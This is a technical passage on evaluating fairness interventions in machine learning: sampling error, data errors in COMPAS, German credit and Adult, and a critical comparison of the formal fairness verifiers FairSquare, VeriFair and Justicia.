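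Barrainkua and colleagues estimate the probability that one method is actually better than another on both accuracy and fairness. For each group, they count the four kinds of outcome (true and false positives, true and false negatives), then repeatedly draw plausible underlying rates from those counts. On German credit, an in-processing method had an accuracy of 0.73 and a true positive rate gap of 0.05, compared with 0.71 and 0.11 for a post-processing method. The probability that the in-processing method was better on both measures was only 0.305.

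This probability is likely too low, because Barrainkua and colleagues also simulate a new test set in each repetition, which roughly doubles the variance. That is right for predicting another experiment of the same size, but a developer making a claim about the population can skip this step. The procedure also gives intervals for the ratio and the equalised odds difference, which have no simple formula.

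A paper that tests three datasets, two protected attributes and five measures makes 30 comparisons. At the 5% level, about one or two would look significant by chance even if the method had no effect. Choosing the main measure in advance reduces this risk. Friedler and colleagues found that many fairness measures are strongly correlated, and recommend reporting at least group error rates and either the ratio or the difference in selection rates.

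### Classifiers that treat nearly everyone alike

A classifier that gives nearly everyone the same decision has small gaps between groups, regardless of how good it is. The table compares two invented examples with a constant rule, which gives everyone the more common label. The examples' group sizes and base rates are close to those of the Adult and German credit datasets.

| | Rejects nearly everyone (Adult) | Approves nearly everyone (German credit) |
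|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, men | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Selection rate, women | 0.5% | 96.1% |
| Statistical parity difference | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| Ratio of rejection rates | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy | 0.773 | 0.710 |
| Accuracy of a constant rule | 0.761 | 0.700 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Macro-F1 of a constant rule | 0.43 | 0.41 |

A classifier that rejects nearly everyone and one that approves nearly everyone both look almost perfectly fair when measured by the difference in selection rates between groups. The ratio of selection rates reveals the problem only in the classifier that rejects nearly everyone. On German credit, a failing classifier tends towards approval, so the developer also needs the ratio of rejection rates.

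Comparing each classifier's accuracy with that of the constant rule reveals both cases, because each classifier is only about one point better. On 300 people, an accuracy of 0.71 has a margin of error of about ±0.05, so a one-point gain over the constant rule is no evidence of skill. Barrainkua and colleagues quote four accuracies for German credit, 0.73, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.61, and the last two are below the 0.70 achieved by approving everyone.

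Macro-F1 is low for both classifiers because they miss nearly all members of the rarer class. The first identifies 6% of high earners, and the second identifies 6% of bad risks.

### The follow-up error in the COMPAS file

ProPublica collected arrest records up to the end of March 2016 for people whom the COMPAS system had scored in 2013 and 2014. To study reoffending within two years, it needed two full years of records for each person, so scores could be dated no later than April 1, 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica applied this cut-off only to people who had not reoffended. ProPublica kept 998 reoffenders scored after the cut-off, so everyone in the file with a later score date is a reoffender.

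Dropping the 998 reduces the file from 7,214 people to 6,216 and the reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The effects on fairness results are uneven:

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate, Black defendants | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Reoffending rate, white defendants | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Label gap | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| False positive rate of the COMPAS score, Black defendants | 0.448 | 0.448 |
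| False positive rate of the COMPAS score, white defendants | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| Accuracy of the COMPAS score | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| Accuracy of predicting that nobody reoffends | 0.549 | 0.638 |

The label gap is almost the same in both files, and reweighing gives a Black defendant who did not reoffend a weight of about 1.12 in each. The false positive rates cannot change, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend. Barenstein concedes that the mistake may have limited practical importance.

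The error in ProPublica's COMPAS file matters more for detecting collapsed classifiers. The COMPAS score is ten percentage points more accurate than the constant rule in that file, but only two points more accurate in the corrected one. A classifier with an accuracy of 0.66, typical of published results on COMPAS, therefore looks useful when compared with the constant rule in ProPublica's file but barely useful when compared with it in the corrected file, although retraining on the corrected file could raise its accuracy. The error also makes the two labels look almost equally common, and Chen and her colleagues attribute the methods' better results on COMPAS to that balance.

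Calmon and colleagues' classifier experiment used 7,214 records, the size of the uncorrected file. Oldfield and colleagues' version of the data probably has the same error, since 47% of its 5,278 people reoffended. One line of code fixes the error by removing everyone with a screening date after April 1, 2014.

### Who counts as a woman in German credit

The dataset stores sex and marital status in a single column. The original documentation listed each code as belonging to one sex, and researchers used it to separate men from women. The corrected code table, in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), shows that single men share code 2 with women who are or have been married, so researchers cannot recover every applicant's sex from the file.

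The group that papers call "women" therefore includes an unknown number of single men. If a third of the group were men with the same base rate as other men, the gap in the file would be only two-thirds of the true gap. The label gap of 0.075 may also mostly reflect marital status. Results by sex on this dataset, including the gains and failures of both methods, are weak evidence of how the methods treat women. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* nonetheless splits the column into sex and marital status and uses sex as the protected attribute. Age is a better choice of protected attribute because it does not have this problem.

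The old documentation contains other mistakes, such as reversed codes for foreign workers, which make it appear that fewer than 5% of the borrowers are German. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, point out that this leaves numerical results unchanged, because a classifier uses the codes and not their names. Optimised pre-processing is a partial exception, because the developer sets the penalty for each edit according to what the categories mean, so a wrong code table can lead to wrong penalties.

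The sample covers only people to whom a bank in southern Germany lent money between 1973 and 1975, so it has no rejected applicants, and its compilers deliberately oversampled bad loans. Its 70% share of good risks and the selection rates that classifiers learn from the sample therefore don't match what a lender would see.

### Adult's income cut-off

Adult's $50,000 income cut-off is arbitrary and was high for 1994, the year of the survey. Fabris and colleagues note that accuracy and fairness are both very sensitive to it.

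A simple model shows why. Suppose the logarithms of men's and women's incomes follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women are above the cut-off, as in Adult. Moving the cut-off then gives:

| Men above the cut-off | Women above the cut-off | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 30% | 11% | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 24% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
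| 80% | 55% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The incomes are the same in every row, so a method's gain on Adult is measured at only one income cut-off. A method that does well at $50,000 may do less well at a lower cut-off, where the labels are more balanced.

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues rebuilt the Adult data from census sources, found further oddities that limit what it can show about other populations, and published newer datasets to replace it. Fairlearn's *acs income* provides one of these with income as a whole number, so researchers can test several cut-offs. They should report the results for every cut-off they test, since choosing the best one afterwards would bring back the multiple-comparisons problem.

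### Whether to keep using COMPAS

Even with the follow-up error corrected, COMPAS may still be a poor benchmark. Bao, Zhou and colleagues argue in *It's COMPASlicated* that COMPAS and similar risk-score datasets are poorly suited to comparing algorithms, because they contain measurement errors and biases and support only limited claims about real outcomes. The COMPAS label records rearrest, which depends on policing as well as crime. Criminal history, the main input, also depends on policing.

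Suppose 40% of both Black and white defendants reoffend, but police rearrest 90% of the Black reoffenders and 60% of the white ones. The recorded reoffending rates are then 36% and 24%, and the 12-point gap comes entirely from policing. Reweighing would remove this gap from the training data, which is the right correction here. But a researcher who measures true and false positive rates against the recorded labels could wrongly conclude that the corrected classifier had become less fair. Testing on more data from the same source would not reveal the mistake.

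Researchers who still use COMPAS mostly defend it as a common reference point. In *Beyond Incompatibility*, Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022) include it for technical comparison with earlier work. They advise using their own method only where the recorded outcomes are sufficiently reliable, and recommend methods that equalise selection rates where groups cannot be meaningfully compared. Fabris and colleagues also see some merit in the three standard datasets, which come from real human processes and were not invented to suit an algorithm. But they advise scepticism towards broad claims about the real world based on them.

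The defence is reasonable if COMPAS is used only to check whether a program reproduces a published result or whether a method narrows a recorded gap. Results on COMPAS cannot show that a method would make court decisions fairer. Someone who wants comparability should run the tests on both the original and the corrected file.

Replacement datasets are now easier to find. Fabris and colleagues describe more than two hundred datasets used in fairness research. Cooper and colleagues released cleaned US mortgage application data, including 244,107 records for New York in 2017, enough to nearly eliminate sampling error. FairGround, a 2025 collection, makes it easier to run one method on many datasets. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) loads the data for three of its eight evaluations from FairGround and replaces Adult with the newer census data, but keeps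 COMPAS.

### The order of the checks

The cheapest checks come first, because a failure there makes the later ones pointless.

1. Check the file. Count the people in each (group, label) cell, remove COMPAS cases with late screening dates, split German credit by age instead of sex, and choose the cut-offs for the census data.
2. Compute the 95% margin for the planned test set from the group counts. If it is wider than the gap to be closed, find more data before training anything.
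3. Write down the main measure, the protected attribute and the smallest gain that would matter.
4. Train the untreated and treated classifiers on the same splits, with the same tuning for both.
5. Look for collapse. Compare accuracy and macro-F1 with those of a constant rule, and compute the ratio for approvals and for rejections. If the treated classifier is no better than the constant rule, discard the gain.
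6. Compute the change in the gap split by split, repeating any random edits, and use the corrected standard error for its interval.
7. If the interval excludes zero, check that the gain also beats random replacement of decisions at the same gap.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 on a newer dataset that played no part in choosing the method or its settings.

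## Turning a fairness claim into a formal verification problem

A sample-based audit counts a classifier's decisions on a test set, so its selection rates carry sampling error, such as the ±0.11 margin on a gap in German credit. A distribution-based verifier instead takes the classifier and a population model, which gives the probability of each kind of person in each group, and calculates how often the classifier would select a member of each group.

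Suppose a classifier accepts only applicants who have a degree, five years' experience and a reference. Among women, 30% have the degree, 20% the experience and 40% the reference, and the three are independent. The selection rate for women is then 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024. A test set with 30 women will include no woman with all three 48% of the time, and an audit on that test set will report a selection rate of zero for women. A verifier given the three percentages will return 0.024 every time.

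Formal verification gives an exact answer for a stated classifier and a stated population model, but it doesn't make the population model correct. Somebody still has to estimate the shares in that model, usually from the same kind of data that an audit would use.

### FairSquare: adding up boxes

*Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews, 2016) proposed treating fairness like other properties that engineers prove about programs, such as never dividing by zero. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presented a tool for this, FairSquare. The user supplies the classifier, a small program that generates random members of the population, and a condition such as "the ratio of selection rates is above 0.85". FairSquare turns both programs into one logical formula about numbers. A group such as women who are selected corresponds to a region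 in a space with one dimension for each random quantity, and the group's probability is the region's volume, weighted by how common each point is. Irregular regions are hard to measure, but the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities along its sides. FairSquare therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that finds numbers satisfying a formula, to find non-overlapping boxes inside the region. Their total probability is a lower bound. Doing the same outside the region gives an upper bound, and FairSquare stops once the bounds show which side of the threshold the ratio is on.

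Albarghouthi and colleagues give the example of a program that hires people who went to a top-five college or have enough experience relative to their college's rank. The program does not use ethnicity, but in the population model members of a minority attend colleges ranked five places lower. FairSquare proved that the ratio of hiring rates is below 0.9. When the researchers made experience count five times as much, FairSquare proved that the ratio is above 0.9.

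They also trained small classifiers on the Adult data and ran 39 tests, limiting each stage of the calculation to 900 seconds. FairSquare settled 32. Linear classifiers have slanted boundaries, which boxes fit badly. After 900 seconds on one linear classifier with six features, FairSquare had only established that the ratio was between 0.02 and 35.3.

### VeriFair: simulating people until the answer is clear

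Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, replaced the volume calculation with simulation. Their tool, VeriFair, draws random people from the population model, runs the classifier on them and keeps a running selection rate for each group. After n people from a group, the true rate lies within

ε = √( (0.6 × ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) × ln(24/δ)) ÷ n )

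of the running rate, except with probability δ. An ordinary 95% margin holds only if the sample size is fixed in advance, so a program that checked it after every person and stopped at a convenient moment would be wrong too often. This formula holds whenever the program stops. VeriFair combines the two groups' margins into a margin on the ratio, and stops when that margin excludes the threshold.

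The first example from Bastani and colleagues shows how much simulation this takes. A program offers a job to anyone from a top-five college or with more than five years' experience. In the population model, men have 15 years' experience on average and women 10, with a standard deviation of 5. The offer rates are 0.978 for men and 0.845 for women, a ratio of 0.86, which passes the four-fifths test. For a one in ten billion chance of a wrong verdict, the formula requires about 17,000 simulated people of each sex. It would require far fewer if the ratio were further from 0.8, but at exactly 0.8 VeriFair would never finish.

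VeriFair can take much longer to check a fairness claim when the threshold is close to the true value. One test used a neural network that recognises sketches of dogs, which had 16 million parameters together with the network that generated the sketches. The question was whether the true positive rate for sketches from outside the United States was at least 85% of the rate for American ones. The true ratio was about 59%, and VeriFair took about ten minutes. With the threshold set to 59%, it had not finished after 96 hours.

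VeriFair only has to run the classifier, so the classifier's internal structure doesn't matter. On FairSquare's 39 tests, it was faster than FairSquare in 30 and finished all of them within 200 seconds. Unlike FairSquare, it has a tiny probability of error. That probability covers only chance error in the simulation, so a wrong population model produces a wrong answer with the same apparent certainty.

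### The same classifiers under different population models

The 39 tests combine 13 classifiers with three population models, all fitted to the same income data. One model treats all features as independent of each other and of sex. The other two are Bayesian networks, which let some features depend on others. The second network adds a rule that one feature must not exceed another. VeriFair's verdicts, with a pass mark of 0.85, were:

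| Population model | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 13 | 0 |
| Bayesian network | 6 | 7 |
| Bayesian network with the extra rule | 6 | 7 |

Albarghouthi and colleagues expected the result in the first row. If sex is unrelated to every other feature, those features are distributed the same way for men and women, so a classifier that doesn't use sex must select both at equal rates. They write that under this population model "all programs will be fair", and they use it only as a baseline. None of their five decision trees uses sex, yet three are unfair under both networks. A verifier can therefore detect proxies such as job type or marital status only if its population model links them to the protected attribute.

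The tests also covered two repaired classifiers. One was an unfair tree, repaired by changing a low-salary decision to a high one with a probability of 15%. The repaired tree passed under all three models, but its accuracy on the training data fell from 79% to 76%.

### Justicia, step by step

Justicia, the verifier that Ghosh and colleagues published in 2021, uses logic to calculate the selection rates themselves, where FairSquare and VeriFair test a condition. Its main version works as follows:

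1. Write the classifier as a logical formula that is true exactly when the decision is favourable. The formula has to be in conjunctive normal form (CNF), an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of yes-or-no variables or their opposites.
2. For each group, estimate the probability that each variable is true among the group's members.
3. Combine the formula, these probabilities and the group's identity into a stochastic satisfiability (SSAT) problem.
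4. Have an SSAT solver calculate the probability that the formula is true. This is the group's selection rate.
5. Compute the disparate impact ratio and the statistical parity difference from the groups' selection rates.
6. For the equalised odds difference, repeat steps 2 to 4 twice, using only people with a favourable label and then only people with an unfavourable one. This gives each group's true and false positive rates.

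The calculation treats the features as independent within each group. With 40 groups, computing the ratio and the difference requires solving 40 SSAT problems, and computing equalised odds requires another 80.

Ordinary satisfiability asks whether any combination of true and false values makes a formula true. SSAT, which the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1985 to model games against nature, asks how probable it is that the formula comes out true when nature sets some variables at random and a player chooses others. The solver takes the variables in the order in which the problem lists them:

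- For a random variable that is true with probability p, the result is p × (result if true) + (1 − p) × (result if false).
- For a variable that the player chooses in order to make the formula true, it is the larger of the two results.
- For a variable that an opponent chooses, it is the smaller of the two.

In step 3, the features are the random variables. The protected attributes are chosen variables, but an added clause fixes their values to those of the group in question.

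### Writing a classifier as a formula

A decision tree converts exactly into a Boolean formula. Each test in the tree becomes one yes-or-no variable, even for a numerical feature, since "income ≥ 0.29" is either true or false. The developer lists every path that ends in a rejection, and the classifier accepts anyone who follows none of these paths. A person avoids a path if at least one of its tests has the other outcome, so each path gives an OR, and the condition for acceptance is the AND of these ORs.

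Linear classifiers, including logistic regression with a cut-off, take more work to convert to CNF. They add up weighted features and accept anyone whose total reaches a threshold. Ghosh and colleagues scale the weights to between −1 and 1, round them to integers and convert the resulting inequality to CNF. They presumably multiply the scaled weights by some factor before rounding, since otherwise only −1, 0 and 1 would remain. The conversion usually adds helper variables and produces a long formula, which a developer can shorten by setting small weights to zero.

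The answer is then exact for the simplified classifier, which may decide differently from the real one. Suppose a degree has a weight of 0.62, experience 0.48 and a reference 0.31, and the threshold is 0.8. The classifier accepts people with a degree and at least one of the other two. After rounding to tenths, experience and a reference add up to exactly 0.8, so any two of the three are enough. The formula is then

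(degree ∨ experience) ∧ (degree ∨ reference) ∧ (experience ∨ reference),

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". If the developer drops the reference because its weight is small, only people with both a degree and experience get in. If each feature is true for half of a group, independently of the others, the selection rate is 37.5% for the original classifier, 50% after rounding and 25% without the reference. These numbers are chosen to sit close to the threshold, and most real classifiers would change less. A developer can check by running the simplified classifier and the original on the same test cases and counting the disagreements.

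Numerical features in a linear classifier also have to become yes-or-no variables. Justicia splits each feature's range into intervals and creates one variable for each interval. Each variable's weight is the feature's original weight times the average value in the interval. If income runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.8, four equal intervals get weights of about 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Everyone in an interval then counts as having the same income. More intervals bring the formula closer to the original classifier but make it longer.

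### The insurance example

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate the method on the health insurance tree, which uses fitness and income but not age. Let F stand for "fitness ≥ 0.61", I for "income ≥ 0.29" and J for "income ≥ 0.69". People who pass the fitness test need I to be true, and everyone else needs J to be true. The two paths to rejection are therefore "F and not I" and "neither F nor J". With ¬ for "not", the formula for acceptance is

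(¬F ∨ I) ∧ (F ∨ J).

To solve the SSAT problem for a group, take F first. If F is true, the second clause is satisfied and the first reduces to I. If F is false, the first is satisfied and the second reduces to J. The selection rate is therefore

Pr[F] × Pr[I] + (1 − Pr[F]) × Pr[J].

I and J are not independent, because anyone with an income of at least 0.69 also has an income of at least 0.29. This doesn't affect the result here because no path through the tree uses both tests. For other formulas, Ghosh and colleagues suggest adding a clause that links such variables.

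| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pr[F] | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Pr[I] | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Pr[J] | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Selection rate from these probabilities | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.43 |

With group-specific probabilities, the rate for people over 40 is 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.18 = 0.188. (The paper prints 0.18.) The disparate impact ratio is 0.188 ÷ 0.723 = 0.26, and the statistical parity difference is 0.54.

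With the overall probabilities, both age groups get 0.41 × 0.93 + 0.59 × 0.09 = 0.43. The ratio is 1 and the difference 0, so the tree looks perfectly fair. Age doesn't appear in the formula and the probabilities are the same for everyone, so the result can't depend on age.

Even as an average, 0.43 is slightly too low. The two age groups are about the same size, so the tree selects about (0.72 + 0.19) ÷ 2 = 46% of people. The figures differ because the overall probabilities don't reflect that people who fail the fitness test are mostly older and therefore more likely to have a high income.

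### The faster search and what it misses

Solving one problem per group becomes slow when there are many protected attributes, because the number of groups multiplies. Five races, two sexes and four age bands make 40 groups. Ghosh and colleagues therefore offer a variant, Justicia_learn, that finds the most and least favoured groups with two SSAT problems instead of one per group. It puts the protected attributes first in the SSAT problem and lets the solver choose their values. The solver takes the larger result at each choice, so it finds the group with the highest selection rate. For the lowest rate, the program does the same with the formula for rejection and subtracts the result from 1.

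However, the two versions of the algorithm, as printed, use different probabilities. The group-by-group version estimates each feature's probability within the group, while the faster one estimates it once for the whole population. On the insurance tree, the faster version would return 0.43 as the highest rate. Its second problem uses the formula (¬F ∨ ¬I) ∧ (F ∨ ¬J), which has a probability of 0.57, so the lowest rate would also be 0.43. The reported ratio would be 1, but the real one is 0.26.

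Ghosh and colleagues' illustration of the faster version has the same problem. They add sex to the classifier, so that men who pass the fitness test no longer need any income: (¬F ∨ I ∨ male) ∧ (F ∨ J). Using the overall probabilities, they report that the classifier favours men under 40 most, with a rate of 0.46, and women under 40 least, with a rate of 0.43. The table compares these rates with those from age-specific probabilities, assuming that men and women of the same age have the same fitness and income.

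| Group | Overall probabilities | Age-specific probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Men under 40 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Women under 40 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Men 40 and over | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Women 40 and over | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Lowest rate ÷ highest rate | 0.94 | 0.23 |

The faster version would easily pass the four-fifths test, although the real ratio is 0.23. It also picks out the wrong group, since women under 40 have the second-highest selection rate of the four groups, nearly four times that of older men and women. Age does not affect the rates in the first column, so the solver's choice of "under 40" was arbitrary.

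The paper's proof that the two versions always agree assumes that both use the same probabilities. That is true if every feature is equally common in all groups, but then there are no proxies to find. The faster version still detects classifiers that use the protected attribute directly, as the extra rule for men does.

One repair would give each feature a separate random variable for each group, with that group's probability, and add clauses that select the right copy once the solver has chosen the group. In the insurance tree, fitness and the two income variables would each have one copy for people under 40 and another for people over 40. The search would then return 0.72 and 0.19. But the number of variables would grow with the number of groups, so the search might lose much of its speed advantage.

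The released software may not follow the printed algorithm. A developer can check by running the insurance tree through it. A ratio near 0.26 means the program uses group-specific probabilities, and a ratio near 1 means it doesn't.

### The accuracy test and the figure of 0.99

Ghosh and colleagues used the insurance tree to compare Justicia with FairSquare, VeriFair and AIF360, which counts decisions on a sample:

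| | Exact | Justicia | AIF360 | FairSquare | VeriFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Statistical parity difference | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | not computed | not computed |

The Justicia paper describes the method's error as less than 1%. The error is about one percentage point on each measure, which for the ratio is 4% of the true value. Simple counting was equally accurate, so this test does not show that formal verification is more accurate than an audit.

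The two values of 0.99 are almost exactly what overall probabilities produce, since a tree that doesn't use age then has a ratio of 1. They would be a serious failure if FairSquare and VeriFair had been given the right population, but neither the paper nor its appendix on the experimental set-up specifies the population model that the two tools received. The appendix says only that Justicia and FairSquare take a distribution of the attributes as input, which the researchers computed on test data.

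Both tools can handle features that depend on the group. FairSquare's hiring example relies on a link between ethnicity and college rank, and VeriFair's job example relies on a link between sex and experience. In the income data tests, both tools classified some trees as unfair even though those trees did not use sex as an input. If VeriFair had been given the age-specific distributions for the insurance tree, about 400 simulated people from each age group would have been enough, according to its formula, to prove the ratio below 0.8, again with a one in ten billion chance of error.

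The most likely explanation is that the comparison gave FairSquare and VeriFair a model in which fitness and income were unrelated to age, but gave Justicia age-specific probabilities. If so, the 0.99 reflects the input, and the table doesn't show which tool is more accurate. Rerunning all three with the same age-specific model would show whether this explanation is correct.

The gaps in the second row may also come from the set-up. FairSquare and VeriFair both allow subtraction in their conditions, so a user can check with either tool whether the difference in selection rates is below a limit. Both are built to check a threshold, whereas Justicia returns the value. Ghosh and colleagues also say that the older verifiers can't handle groups defined by several attributes. Bastani and colleagues give a condition for several minority groups at once, though they didn't test it. Rare groups would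 slow VeriFair down, because it generates people at random and discards those who aren't in the group it needs.

### Stability against counting

Another experiment supports the claim that Justicia is more robust than an audit. When Ghosh and colleagues varied the sample size, the standard deviation of Justicia's results was roughly 10 to 100 times lower than AIF360's.

An improvement of this size is hard to explain if both tools used the same sample of people. If a verifier estimates the insurance tree's three probabilities from a sample of each age group and uses them to calculate the selection rate, the standard error is only about 4% smaller than that of simple counting for people under 40, and less than 1% smaller for the older group. The calculation is exact, but the estimates that go into it vary from sample to sample, just as the counts do.

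Justicia may have had more data in this experiment. Using overall probabilities would also make its results very stable, because a classifier that doesn't use the protected attribute then gets a ratio of 1 from every sample. Ghosh and colleagues do not report which version they ran. Until someone repeats the experiment with group-specific probabilities and equal samples, stability is a weak reason to prefer the verifier. Verification has a clearer advantage for rare combinations of features, like the 2.4% of women with all three qualifications, where counting often finds nobody.

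### Run times

Ghosh and colleagues timed the three verifiers on four datasets with a limit of 900 seconds. Ricci contains firefighters' promotion exam results, and Titanic lists the ship's passengers.

| Dataset | Classifier | Justicia | FairSquare | VeriFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci | Decision tree | 0.1 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.2 | over 900 | 2.2 |
| Titanic | Decision tree | 0.1 | 16.0 | 1.2 |
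| | Logistic regression | 0.9 | over 900 | 0.8 |
| COMPAS | Decision tree | 0.1 | 36.9 | 15.9 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.2 | over 900 | 11.3 |
| Adult | Decision tree | 0.2 | over 900 | 295.6 |
| | Logistic regression | 1.0 | over 900 | 61.1 |

Justicia never took more than a second. FairSquare ran out of time in five of the eight cases, including all four logistic regressions, which fits its difficulty with slanted boundaries. VeriFair finished every time, but it was slower than Justicia in all cases except logistic regression on Titanic, where it was slightly faster. At worst it took about 1,500 times as long. The paper's claimed speed-up of one to three orders of magnitude therefore doesn't hold in every case.

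Part of the gap may come from the programming language. Bastani and colleagues rewrote two of their test problems from Python into C++, and VeriFair ran more than 300 times faster on both. A similar speedup on the Adult tree would cut 295.6 seconds to about one. For logistic regression, the tools also solve slightly different problems, since VeriFair can run the classifier unchanged, while Justicia first rounds the weights and splits the numerical features into intervals.

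Ghosh and colleagues also compared the run times of Justicia's own versions on Adult, increasing the number of groups to 40. The run times of the group-by-group versions rose steeply with the number of groups, while the faster search took much less time. But even with 40 groups, the slowest version seems to have needed only a few seconds. For the sex, race and age groups in Adult, COMPAS and German credit, a developer therefore has little to gain from the faster search and is better off with the version that estimates the probabilities within each group.

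## What formal verification found for the two methods

Ghosh and colleagues also used Justicia to test whether reweighing and optimised pre-processing make classifiers fairer. The protected attributes were race and sex for Adult and COMPAS, and age and sex for German credit. For each attribute in each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a decision tree, which gives 12 tasks. In every task, they compared classifiers trained on the original data, on reweighed data and on data edited by optimised pre-processing.

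The evaluation used five-fold cross-validation. Each round trained the classifier on four folds and estimated the feature probabilities from the fifth. Justicia then calculated the three measures from the classifier and these probabilities. For German credit, each fold has only 200 people, so the sampling error in these probabilities is large.

Each cell in the table gives the untreated, reweighed and optimised figures, in that order. Higher is better for the ratio, and lower is better for the other two measures. The German credit rows come from an appendix to the preprint because Ghosh and colleagues left them out of the conference paper.

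| Task | Learner | Disparate impact ratio | Statistical parity difference | Equalised odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | Logistic | 0.23 / 0.85 / 0.59 | 0.09 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.13 / 0.03 / 0.10 |
| | Tree | 0.82 / 0.60 / 0.67 | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.07 / 0.05 / 0.03 |
| Adult, sex | Logistic | 0.03 / 0.61 / 0.62 | 0.16 / 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.30 / 0.02 / 0.06 |
| | Tree | 0.00 / 0.73 / 0.95 | 0.14 / 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.47 / 0.03 / 0.04 |
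| COMPAS, race | Logistic | 0.34 / 0.36 / 0.47 | 0.39 / 0.33 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.33 / 0.18 |
| | Tree | 0.61 / 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.18 / 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.17 / 0.16 / 0.16 |
| COMPAS, sex | Logistic | 0.48 / 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.23 / 0.09 / 0.10 | 0.17 / 0.19 / 0.07 |
| | Tree | 0.94 / 0.78 / 0.63 | 0.02 / 0.09 / 0.18 | 0.07 / 0.05 / 0.16 |
| German, age | Logistic | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.31 | 0.45 / 0.03 / 0.12 | 0.65 / 0.04 / 0.14 |
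| | Tree | 0.00 / 0.56 / 0.12 | 0.35 / 0.02 / 0.22 | 0.36 / 0.05 / 0.28 |
| German, sex | Logistic | 0.27 / 0.46 / 0.17 | 0.03 / 0.02 / 0.07 | 0.10 / 0.08 / 0.13 |
| | Tree | 0.35 / 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.05 / 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.06 / 0.16 / 0.17 |

### Counting the gains

Ghosh and colleagues print the improvements in bold but do not count them. Each method has 36 results to compare with the untreated classifier:

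| Method | Learner | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Logistic | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| | Tree | 11 | 0 | 7 |
| Optimised | Logistic | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| | Tree | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Reweighing improved 27 of the 36 results and optimised pre-processing improved 25. Ghosh and colleagues similarly conclude that the methods generally work but sometimes fail, especially with decision trees.

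The count weights a change of 0.01 the same as one of 0.62. Ignoring changes of 0.02 or less leaves reweighing with 19 improvements and 7 deteriorations, and optimised pre-processing with 23 and 10. Reweighing with trees then has 6 improvements and 7 deteriorations, and all 6 improvements come from two tasks, Adult by sex and German credit by age.

The 36 results also overlap as evidence, because the three measures describe the same classifier and usually move together, though they can disagree. Reweighing the logistic regression on COMPAS by sex improved the ratio from 0.48 to 0.80 but slightly worsened the equalised odds difference, from 0.17 to 0.19. This fits the analysis by Yu and colleagues, in which reweighing makes equalised odds possible but doesn't guarantee them. Optimised pre-processing cut the equalised odds difference to 0.07.

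### Improved is not the same as fair

Only 3 of the 24 treated classifiers reach a ratio of 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. They are the reweighed logistic regressions on Adult by race (0.85) and COMPAS by sex (0.80), and the tree trained on optimised data for Adult by sex (0.95). The COMPAS ratio is rounded, so its exact value may be below the threshold.

Two of the 12 untreated classifiers also reach 0.8, a slightly higher proportion. Both are trees, and both fall below the threshold after either treatment, so a developer would have needed to measure the ratio first to avoid this. On Adult by race, the ratio falls from 0.82 to 0.60 with reweighing and 0.67 with optimised pre-processing. On COMPAS by sex, it falls from 0.94 to 0.78 and 0.63 respectively.

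The example that Ghosh and colleagues highlight is the logistic regression on Adult by race, where reweighing lifted the ratio from 0.23 to 0.85. The table doesn't give the selection rates behind this, but they can be estimated:

highest rate = difference ÷ (1 − ratio)

lowest rate = ratio × highest rate.

These are approximate, because the published figures are presumably averages over five folds. For the untreated classifier, they give a highest rate of about 12% and a lowest rate of about 3%. After reweighing, the difference of 0.01 could have been between 0.005 and 0.015 before rounding, so the lowest rate could be between 3% and 9%. The worst-off group's rate may therefore have tripled, or it may hardly have changed while the best-off group's rate fell. Either way, the classifier predicts a high income for far fewer people than the 24% who have one.

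### Reading the German credit figures

On German credit by age, the reweighed logistic regression has a selection-rate ratio of 0.00 between the groups, the worst possible, but a difference of only 0.03, which is close to parity. Both values are correct if the classifier selects about 3% of one group and almost nobody in the other. Such a classifier gives nearly everyone the same prediction, as the one reweighed by age did in Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver's test.

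The fall in the difference from 0.45 to 0.03 is weak evidence of a gain, because replacing a random 93% of the untreated classifier's decisions with one fixed decision would produce the same fall.

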